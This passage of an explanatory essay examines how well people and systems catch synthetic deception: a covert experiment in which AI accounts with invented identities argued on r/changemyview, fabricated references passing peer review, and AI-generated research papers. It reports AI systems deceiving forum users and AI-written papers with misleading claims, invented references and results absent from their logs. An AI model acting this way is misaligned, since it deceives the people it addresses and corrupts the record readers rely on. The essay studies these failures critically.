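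The forum's rules may have kept others quiet too. Rule 3 discourages users from accusing each other of bad faith, and when the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not bar discussion of the fake accounts. Until then, a reader who suspected something and followed the rule could only report it privately, where the researchers would not have seen it. Silence on r/changemyview is therefore weaker evidence that nobody suspected anything than it would be on X, where people freely called Netanyahu's videos fake.

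The number of accounts also limits what the experiment can show. Only 13 accounts stayed active throughout, and exposing one would probably have drawn attention to all its comments, so the sample is better counted as 13 accounts than as about 1,500 comments. If readers publicly exposed one such account in ten, there would still be about a 25% chance (0.9^13) that they exposed none of the 13. If they exposed one in five, the chance would be about 5%. The experiment shows that a crowd can easily miss most AI accounts, but not whether it would catch one in ten or none at all. It also gives no false positive rate, since the researchers did not count how often readers wrongly suspected human commenters.

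Most readers saw too little of the AI text to notice patterns that appear only across many comments. The median comment was 226 words long, and the 1,532 comments in the archive were spread over 1,515 discussions, so almost nobody saw two together. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments cited an outside source such as a law or a report, and 65% appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments claimed no authority of any kind. Those studies covered other discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

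Readers could have opened an account's profile and read its comments in sequence. MacGregor said that when the moderators examined the accounts on the researchers' list, the comments were indeed AI-generated. But the moderators already knew that these accounts had used AI, and a reader who checked the profile of every fluent commenter would spend a lot of time checking real people.

### What Reddit's systems and the moderators caught

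Reddit's systems detected the AI accounts better than its users did. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025, Washington Post) reports that, according to the researchers, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 initial accounts within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other users can't see what it posts. Reddit later told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), which is consistent with 21 of 34, or 62%.

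It is not clear why the 21 accounts were banned. New accounts that post long replies at a steady rate may look like spam whether a person or an AI writes the text. Reddit evidently did not link the accounts to each other, because its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. The bans came quickly, but the researchers carried on with the remaining 13 accounts. Someone running a real influence campaign could also have opened more.

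The volunteer moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers on 17 March 2025. By the moderators' count, the accounts had posted about 1,700 comments over four months. That was around 14 a day on a forum that received about 7,000 a day, or one comment in 500. MacGregor said the moderators already had so many reported comments to review that they had recruited him to help, and he doubted that they could have investigated his bot even if he had reported it.

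Moderators' usual clues would not have helped much. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. One, from r/changemyview, said that a suspicious post often differed in style from the same user's replies to other people. The experiment's accounts showed no such difference, because AI wrote everything. That moderator did not trust detection software by itself and always tried to talk to the user first. Another moderator found that a detector wrongly flagged very short texts.

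Detectors still have trouble recognising AI-written Reddit comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector that could reliably recognise comments from only one model, GPT-4o. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so a similar tool might well have missed some of their comments.

### What the ethics commission knew

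In April 2024, before the first comment appeared, the researchers asked the ethics commission of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. One of its four studies would use chatbots in online forums, including Reddit.

The commission called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Full compliance would have ended the covert experiment, since the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. But the commission's recommendations are not legally binding, and the university held the researchers responsible for what they did next. In their draft paper, the researchers wrote that the commission had approved the study.

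The commission may also have assessed a different experiment from the one that took place. According to the moderators, it had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators that a provision allowed group applications before the details of each study were settled. If the commission did assess a different experiment, it could not have examined the profiling of users, and probably could not have examined the invented identities either.

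Unlike the photo agencies in the SalamPix case, which did not recognise fakes, the commission knew that researchers wanted to put chatbots in a forum. It lacked the power to stop them, and it did not make sure that the people who had that power knew. The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. MacGregor thought the researchers meant well and blamed a system in which nobody was in a position to say no.

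### After the disclosure

The moderators kept the news private for 40 days while they questioned the researchers and complained to the university. In response, the university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review. But it refused to oppose publication, arguing that the study's insights were important and the risks to users minimal.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment, and the reaction brought results that the private complaint had not. Reddit announced legal demands and banned the remaining accounts, and within four days the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. The researchers later apologised and said that they had permanently stopped using the data. Readers had not detected the deception, but their anger once they knew about it helped to pressure the university into acting.

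The results remained available after publication was stopped. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the draft that the site saved before the researchers closed public access. In the same article, Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, worries that people will no longer trust that they are arguing with humans. MacGregor removed a death threat, which made the moderators more determined to keep the researchers' names secret, although many users objected.

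The commission now intends to coordinate with online communities before it lets such experiments go ahead. That would protect a forum from researchers who submit their plans for review, but not from people who run AI accounts without any ethics review.

### AI accounts in other discussions

Perhaps readers missed the comments only because nobody had asked them to think about AI. A later experiment makes that explanation less convincing. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into text chats in groups of three, in which one or both of the other members could be AI. The groups worked on a story, an ethical dilemma or a survival puzzle. Participants did not know beforehand that AI might be present, but afterwards they had to label each teammate as AI, human or "not sure":

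| Teammate | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgements) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgements) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

The detection rate was 32% and the false positive rate 28%, a difference that chance could explain. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although speed was a poor guide. Knowing about AI did not significantly help them either. Static text may be a little easier to judge, since people in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) failed to identify the human Reddit conversation only 39% of the time.

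These rates give some support to r/changemyview's rule against accusations. An estimate cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) puts the AI-generated share of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 at around 2.5%. With that share and the rates from the chat experiment, the precision of an accusation would be

0.025 × 0.32 / (0.025 × 0.32 + 0.975 × 0.28) ≈ 3%.

About 97 of every 100 people accused would be human. The figure for Reddit could be lower, because users can check an account's history and need not accuse anyone unless they feel sure. The 2.5% is also uncertain, because it comes from a detector and covers a period that ended before the experiment began.

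The chats did contain evidence that people failed to use. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features of the conversations, such as vocabulary and tone, and it identified the AI in 95% of the groups with one AI and two humans. Its task was much easier than a forum moderator's, because it was trained on other chats with the same AI agents and only had to choose which of three members was the AI. Moderators don't know how many accounts are AI or which models run them.

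People on X may also suspect the wrong accounts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed the accounts that people had submitted to Botometer, a public service that scores how likely an account is to be automated. People mostly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English. The checked accounts later fell silent more often than comparable accounts. Some may have been bots that X removed, but people tired of being called bots also leave.

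Reddit says it has refined its automated tools since the experiment. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), as of November 2026 Reddit asked an account to prove that a person was behind it only if Reddit already suspected that there wasn't one. The 13 accounts that survived the first two weeks of the Zurich experiment might never have faced that check.

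## Invented references in peer-reviewed papers

Thousands of fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, have passed peer review since 2023, although they should be one of the easiest kinds of synthetic deception to catch. Each reference names authors, a title, a journal and a year, and readers can look it up because a public database usually holds a record of the work. Users of r/changemyview could not look up whether the trauma counsellor arguing with them existed.

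An invented reference often misleads the paper's author first. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. The chatbot added a fake reference, which he missed when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed it. Topaz told the story to a Chinese newspaper, in Lin's *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026), and said it made him want to count how many fake references had been published.

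### How a language model invents a reference

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training for this task favours plausible text over accurate text, and that later training on human ratings can make the problem worse by penalising the answer "I don't know". If a famous paper appeared in thousands of reference lists in the training data, the model can probably reproduce its title and authors. An obscure paper may have appeared once or never, but the model has still learned what references on the subject look like. It combines surnames common in the field, a suitable title, a journal that publishes such work and a recent year, without checking that the paper exists.

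Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and looked up the 69,557 they produced. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. All ten models invented more references when he asked for "recent" works than when he asked for "seminal" ones, perhaps because recent papers are rarer in the training data. When he asked the same questions without requesting sources, no model wrote a formal reference. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, likewise found more invalid references when they set stricter citation requirements. These results suggest that an author who asks a chatbot to add five recent sources to a paragraph is more likely to get invented ones.

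Many invented references contain real details. Nature (2026) describes one that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign to an article, did not lead to his preprint.

### What it takes to check one

Naser's procedure is typical. A program searches three public databases for the title and gives the best match a score out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more confirms the reference. The median lookup took 1.2 seconds, so checking a paper with 42 references takes less than a minute.

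A failed lookup does not prove that a reference is fake, because databases miss some books, reports and journals in languages other than English, and authors garble titles. Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 of the references his program had classed as invented, and it found eight. A successful lookup can mislead too. A DOI may lead to a different paper, so the checker has to compare the details as well as click the link. Google Scholar also lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication, so a fake can look real once enough authors have cited it.

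### The conference audits

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detectors, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then checked each one. They found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

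GPTZero sells the checking tool it used, so alarming results are good for its business. But it published all 100 references with its reasons, and anyone can look them up, whereas nobody could check the detector's "96.9 percent" for Netanyahu's café video. The list does not show how many fakes the scan missed.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 fake references by their most obvious fault. In 66, everything was invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real group of authors credited with a paper they never wrote. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari argues that the fakes got through because each had several features that looked right, which was enough to pass reviewers' quick checks. That may be true of the better fakes, but it can't explain the reference credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", or the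 one whose first author was "Firstname Lastname" and which ended with a promise to update its link. The reviewers of those papers had probably not read the reference list at all.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined a larger set for *HalluCitation Matters* (2026): all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They took the references that mentioned one of these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and compared each title with databases using

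similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title),

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. They flagged a reference if no known title scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title could thus contain six wrong characters and still pass. The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then searched for the works by hand. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 295 papers, or one flagged paper in ten.

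The number of flags in a paper was a good guide to whether it contained a fake:

| Flags in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fake | Precision | Share of the 295 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |

A conference that investigated only papers with four flags would rarely waste its time, but it would miss four-fifths of the papers that Sakai and colleagues found, because most of them contain only one or two suspicious references among dozens of good ones.

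The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), and the rate reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of that year. The EMNLP rate is more than three times the NeurIPS rate, but Sakai and colleagues used a broader definition. They also counted a reference as fabricated if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source. Careless people made such mistakes before chatbots existed, but carelessness is unlikely to have increased ninefold within a year, so the rise is better evidence of chatbot use than the level is.

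### The *Lancet* audit

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published Topaz's audit of 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The papers appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 and contain about 126 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, a program fetched the record under that identifier and compared it with the citation. Several filters then screened the flagged references for false alarms, one of which used an AI model to recognise harmless differences such as shortened titles. The program searched four databases for the remaining references. Topaz and his colleagues recorded an ordinary error if it found the work under another identifier, and called the reference fabricated if no database had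 the work.

Of the 97.1 million references that a program could verify, 4,046 were fabricated, spread over 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, rising to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had one or two. A 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery had 18 among the 30 references that the program could verify, and all 18 were credited to real urologists.

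The researchers estimated the method's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real works. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. She noted that the researchers had validated the method on 500 records but said their letter lacked considerable detail about how it worked. A commenter on the article clicked through the letter's own ten references and reported that the Google Scholar links for two returned nothing.

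The audit probably missed far more fake references than it flagged in error. The researchers did not estimate a detection rate, and they left out the 23% of references that had no usable identifier, which is where invented works are most likely to be. Another commenter reported finding more than 300 suspicious papers just by searching reference lists for "Doe J" and "Smith J" together.

Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from four archives. They measured the share that matched nothing before chatbots became common and attributed any later increase to AI, which meant they did not have to judge individual references. For PubMed Central they estimated 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Their estimate would also include any increase with another cause, such as a shift towards citing obscure sources.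 The two figures are too far apart to say with confidence how many fakes there are. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached print.

### A check that nobody had been assigned

Good AI videos are hard to spot even for experts, but a search that takes a second would have exposed most of the invented references. Nobody had the job of running it. Topaz told Lin that the existing review system was never designed to look for fake references. Earlier research had found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, so reviewers were evidently not checking references before AI either. The lack of checking mattered less then, because a reader given a wrong page number could still find the real paper with some effort.

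Reviewers have little reason to start now. Sakai and colleagues describe conferences where reviewers handle many papers on unfamiliar topics and risk having their own submissions rejected if they are late. Spot checks would help only somewhat. Suppose one of a paper's 42 references is fake, and each of four reviewers looks up five chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

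1 − (37/42)⁴ ≈ 40%,

for 20 lookups. A program that looked up all 42 would miss it only if the databases were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references get past moderators at arXiv, who are not expected to audit references but do reject a disproportionate number of papers containing fabricated ones. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Journals may have done better than this suggests, because the sample excluded papers that editors rejected over their references. A journal's prestige offered limited protection, as rates of fabricated references were markedly lower only in the top tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher only in the bottom tenth.

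When Topaz's team finished the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a news item from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works. Publishers had corrected or retracted the other 45 or so, not necessarily because of their references. In most cases probably nobody had told the publisher, so it would be unfair to call this a refusal to act. But the papers were free to read, some for three years, and hardly any reader had checked the references and got a publisher to act.

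Retraction Watch reports that a librarian named Waite grew suspicious of a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, searched for all 14 of its references and found that 12 did not exist. Crowd scrutiny depends on someone becoming suspicious in this way, and readers have little reason to suspect a paper with one fake reference among 42.

### The cost before and after publication

Automated reference checking costs almost nothing. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a free tool, CiteAudit, that checks up to 500 references a day, enough for about 12 papers. The main burden is the human time spent on false alarms. If a person needs five minutes (an assumed figure) to look into each of the 4,104 references flagged in the ACL figures, the whole job takes roughly 340 hours. That is a little over a minute for each paper published, or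 about 70 minutes for each of the 295 papers with a fake reference.

Checking before publication therefore takes less time unless people can correct a published paper with less than 70 minutes of combined work, which seems impossible. Someone has to notice the fake and report it, an editor has to write to the authors, the authors have to reply, and the publisher has to decide and issue a notice. In Waite's case, the author gave Retraction Watch a replacement list with more nonexistent works, then a third list with real ones. Disputed corrections of any kind can take months or years. Meanwhile, other papers cite the fakes, and some of those in the *Lancet* audit already appear in systematic reviews that doctors rely on.

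The advantage shrinks if a conference checks every submission. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter, so checking references only after choosing its papers would take about a quarter of the work. Researchers whose papers were rejected would then not find out about their fake references, and could submit the same papers elsewhere.

False accusations of inventing a reference do less harm before publication, because an editor can privately ask for a copy of the cited paper, and an honest author can usually send one.

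### What a fabricated reference proves

A wrong reference does not show that a paper's result is false. For example, citing a nonexistent survey in the introduction does not affect the proof of a theorem. The fake may not come from the author's own chatbot. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fakes to the reference list of an early version of another paper, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors copy entries from Google Scholar and reference managers.

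Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, nevertheless argued in *The Lancet* that publishers should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on the role the reference plays. Topaz agrees. He would retract the paper with 18 fakes and correct those with one or two incidental ones, many of which he considers honest mistakes. One peer reviewer, commenting on the article, rejected this distinction, arguing that a made-up reference proves the authors had not read what they cited.

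When a reviewer finds an invented reference in a paper, it is fair to trust the others less. But an invented reference does not show that the experiments are wrong, so automatic retraction would withdraw many sound results. The problem is more serious in review articles, because their references are their evidence. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types.

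### New checks and penalties

*HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the AI conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fake references without further review. GPTZero had found more than 50 fakes in papers under review there, including some papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10. ICLR also reported a significant false positive rate, so flagged references need to be confirmed before a paper is rejected. *HALLMARK* adds that many of the available checkers have never been compared on a common test and that they look for different kinds of error, so an organiser can't easily tell which to trust.

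Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if it has more than a few such references or if they undermine it. PLOS was still exploring whether to screen every submission, and it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, which by definition requires intent. The Decoder reports in *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. Sakai and colleagues warn against penalising authors for a fake reference alone, and would rather give them tools to check their own reference lists before submitting. A penalty makes more sense once such a tool is free and authors know about it, because failing to use it is then harder to call an accident.

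### Whether invented references are disappearing

Papers published up to early 2026 show no decline in invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 17 in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, up from three the year before. Its search also produced many false alarms, as only 30 of 464 candidates across several venues turned out to be fake. But these papers, like the latest in the *Lancet* audit, were written largely in 2025, so any effect of publishers' new checks or newer AI models would appear only in later papers.

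On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". This probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), a study published that month by Queen and Zou of Stanford University. They retested 50 well-known findings about language models on newer models. One was a 2023 result that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some models still did.

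Queen and Zou class a finding as "expired" when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so an expired finding could still leave one reference in nine invented. They say that recent models do much better than that, though the label alone doesn't show it. In September, Topaz's team had reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), after asking models to supply references for passages of biomedical text. The results may be compatible, because Topaz's team also looked for real papers with wrong details, and finding support for a particular passage is harder than reviewing a broad topic.

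Both studies measure what models write when researchers prompt them. How many invented references reach print also depends on which models authors use, including older and cheaper ones, and on whether authors check the references. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so even a sudden improvement in autumn 2026 would barely appear in journals before 2027.

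Better models would also leave errors that lookups can't catch. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that point to real papers but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues likewise think real references that don't support the claim are more common and harder to detect than invented ones. To find them, a person or program has to read each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and no journal has the staff to do that for 42 references per submission.

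## Research papers written by AI and sent to peer review

Anyone can look up a paper's references, but most of its other claims are harder to check from outside. Peer reviewers usually receive the text, figures and tables, but not the raw data, code, laboratory records, or experiments the authors ran and left out. They judge whether the paper is consistent and largely trust that the work took place as described. AI systems can now produce the whole paper, including the experiments.

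### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The company Sakana AI and academic partners developed The AI Scientist, a system that turns a broad topic into a finished machine-learning paper. It uses language models to propose ideas, write and run the code, plot the results and write the manuscript. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* how they tested it on real reviewers.

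In 2025 the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. The workshop, which invites studies of ideas that did not work, reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled how to publish such work.

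Passing once in three attempts is a modest result. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. An author whose three papers each had a 70% chance would get at least one accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the system proposed about 40 ideas, and people picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript, without editing its text, code or results. The test therefore shows that an AI-written paper can pass review at this level, but not how often. It also doesn't measure how well reviewers recognise AI writing, since nobody asked them to try.

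Yamada and colleagues examined the successful paper more closely than the reviewers had. The paper tested whether a neural network would handle new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalised sudden changes in its internal representations, and reported no significant improvement. The team found the description of the penalty misleading, because readers could think it applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory) when it applied to the representations of the inputs. One reviewer, who rated the paper 7, did describe it as a penalty on the hidden state. The paper also misinterpreted one figure, made a claim that another figure contradicted, and did not cite the 1997 paper that introduced the type of network it used. A careful reader could have noticed these last three faults, but neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions any of them.

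The most serious fault was visible only in the code, so reviewers saw the scores but could not have known about it. A test set is supposed to contain examples that the network has not seen, but the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. If 57% of the test questions had already appeared in training, a network that had only memorised the answers would score at least 57%.

Each paper took the system about 15 hours to produce and cost about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told the magazine that the main conference forbids purely AI-written papers, but that conferences and journals usually lack tools to detect them reliably. The rule therefore depends heavily on authors' honesty. The system's papers may also have improved since the test, which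 used models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o that newer ones have overtaken. Lu and colleagues found that its papers tended to score higher with newer models, though the scores came from their own AI reviewer.

### FARS: reading the paper and auditing its files

A larger test let reviewers examine the work behind the manuscripts. FARS, a system built by the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that Analemma published all of them, including the weak ones, along with the code, logs and raw results. Publishing every paper avoids the selection that complicates the AI Scientist test.

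Analemma recruited volunteers with experience of peer review, 55 of whom wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They knew that AI had written the papers and were instructed not to assume good faith. They had to rate each paper and compare its claims with the files.

Most of the papers were poor. On ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, the mean rating was 3.17 and no reviewer gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Reviewers scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution, and 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, often because there were too few to support the main claim. Reviewers can find these weaknesses just by reading a paper.

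The audit added something that ordinary review does not offer. In 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers (28%), the reviewer recorded a formal integrity violation. Counting milder problems, 124 reviews described at least one fault from the audit's list. Tang and colleagues define each fault but did not record which evidence exposed it, so the last column below follows from their definitions:

| Fault | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation | Evidence that can expose it |
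|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or confounded experiment | 64 | 22 | Sometimes the paper, sometimes the logs |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 | The paper |
| Vacuous or overconfident writing | 31 | 4 | The paper |
| Method or baseline that does not exist or does not match the code | 22 | 20 | The code or a literature search |
| Results that contradict the logs or appear nowhere in them | 21 | 16 | The logs and raw results |
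| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 | A database and the cited work |
| Mathematical or logical error | 7 | 3 | The paper |
| False claim of novelty | 5 | 1 | Knowledge of earlier work |

(A review can count in several rows.) Mismatched methods and untraceable results, the faults that are hardest to spot in a fluent manuscript, each appeared in fewer than 8% of reviews, but the reviewers who described them usually recorded a violation.

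The same people read the papers and audited the files, and no comparison group saw only the manuscripts. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether some reviewers would have grown suspicious of a fabricated result just by reading, even if they needed the logs to prove it. Tang and colleagues also conclude that violations concentrate in the weakest papers, because reviewers recorded violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper 0 but in only 2.0% of those that gave it 6. But a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally lower the rating, so the figures do not show that a journal could screen out fabrication by rejecting papers that read badly.

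Auditors also missed problems or disagreed about them. Access to a paper's files makes it possible to find a fault, but someone still has to look in the right place. Papers had two reviews on average, but only 47 reviews recorded violations across the 39 papers that had them, or about 1.2 per paper. Only one reviewer raised integrity concerns about the files of one of the best-rated papers, which scored 6, 6 and 4.

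### Formulaic studies of open health data

Some questionable papers would pass even an audit of their files. The American National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the results, and free software loads them directly into an analysis program. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if no two variables were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would produce roughly 12,000 apparent links. A language model can then help write up each one.

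Journal editors and peer reviewers noticed the consequences first, because they kept receiving similar manuscripts. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, cite accounts of such submissions overwhelming some journals. Editors at the *Journal of Global Health* saw the same trends in their own work and published reporting rules titled *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Because editors mainly see submissions to their own journals, outsiders had to measure the pattern by counting papers that many journals had already published.

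Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals, all of which had passed peer review. An average of four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

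As a test, the researchers took the 28 papers about depression, which linked it to such things as vitamin C, blood cadmium and muscle mass. Each reported a p-value below 0.05, meaning that data with no real link would look this striking less than one time in twenty. That is a common standard for one question, but a lax one for 28 questions put to the same survey. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and adjusts the one in rank k:

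adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k.

For 28 results, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The result in 13th place, which concerned inflammatory bowel disease, had a p-value of 0.002. Its corrected value is 0.002 × 28 × 3.93 / 13 ≈ 0.017, which is still significant. Two results tied for 14th and 15th place at 0.008. Their corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 ≈ 0.059, which is just too high, so 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

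Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the number 28 is debatable. It counts only published links, and adding unpublished failed attempts would make the correction stricter. They do not accuse any individual paper, and some of the links may be real. A reviewer of one of these papers would have seen genuine data, a standard method and a significant result, and rerunning the analysis would have reproduced that result.

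Ten of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation used only some of the available survey years, and a reviewer of any one of them who knew the survey could have asked why. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of factor and condition, with at most small changes such as different survey years. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary score to chronic kidney disease. In 67 cases the same journal had published a pairing more than once, which editors could have found by searching their own archives.

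Repetition can make a weak finding look strong. Maupin and colleagues describe three papers that used the same survey to link low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of that survey found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food, but on Google Scholar the three papers had 30 citations and the more thorough one had two.

The problem extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 health data sources. Nine showed growth well above the forecast along with other warning signs, such as increasingly similar titles. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these nine sources, 11,577 more than expected.

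That excess of 11,577 papers is an estimated change in trend, not a count of bad papers, and some of the growth has good causes, such as new data releases. Spick and colleagues also cite a shift in authorship towards China, but an author's country is no evidence against a particular paper. The evidence that AI was involved is also circumstantial, mainly timing and repetitive wording. The researchers cannot tell from outside whether papers came from organised paper mills or from individuals using AI to write faster. A paper misleads readers if its authors searched for any significant link and then presented it as a hypothesis they had set out to test, whether or not they used AI.

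After the pattern became public, PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering studies based only on NHANES without additional research, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). If the excess is a fair guide, about half of the 2025 papers from the nine sources were part of the normal trend, so a complete ban would have rejected about one ordinary paper for every surplus one. Asking for additional research is less crude, because honest authors can supply it. PLOS's own editors still want studies that use open health datasets, which they call a valuable resource in their guidance for authors, *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025).

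### AI reviewers

When manuscripts take little time to produce, peer review becomes the slowest step. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. It also gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

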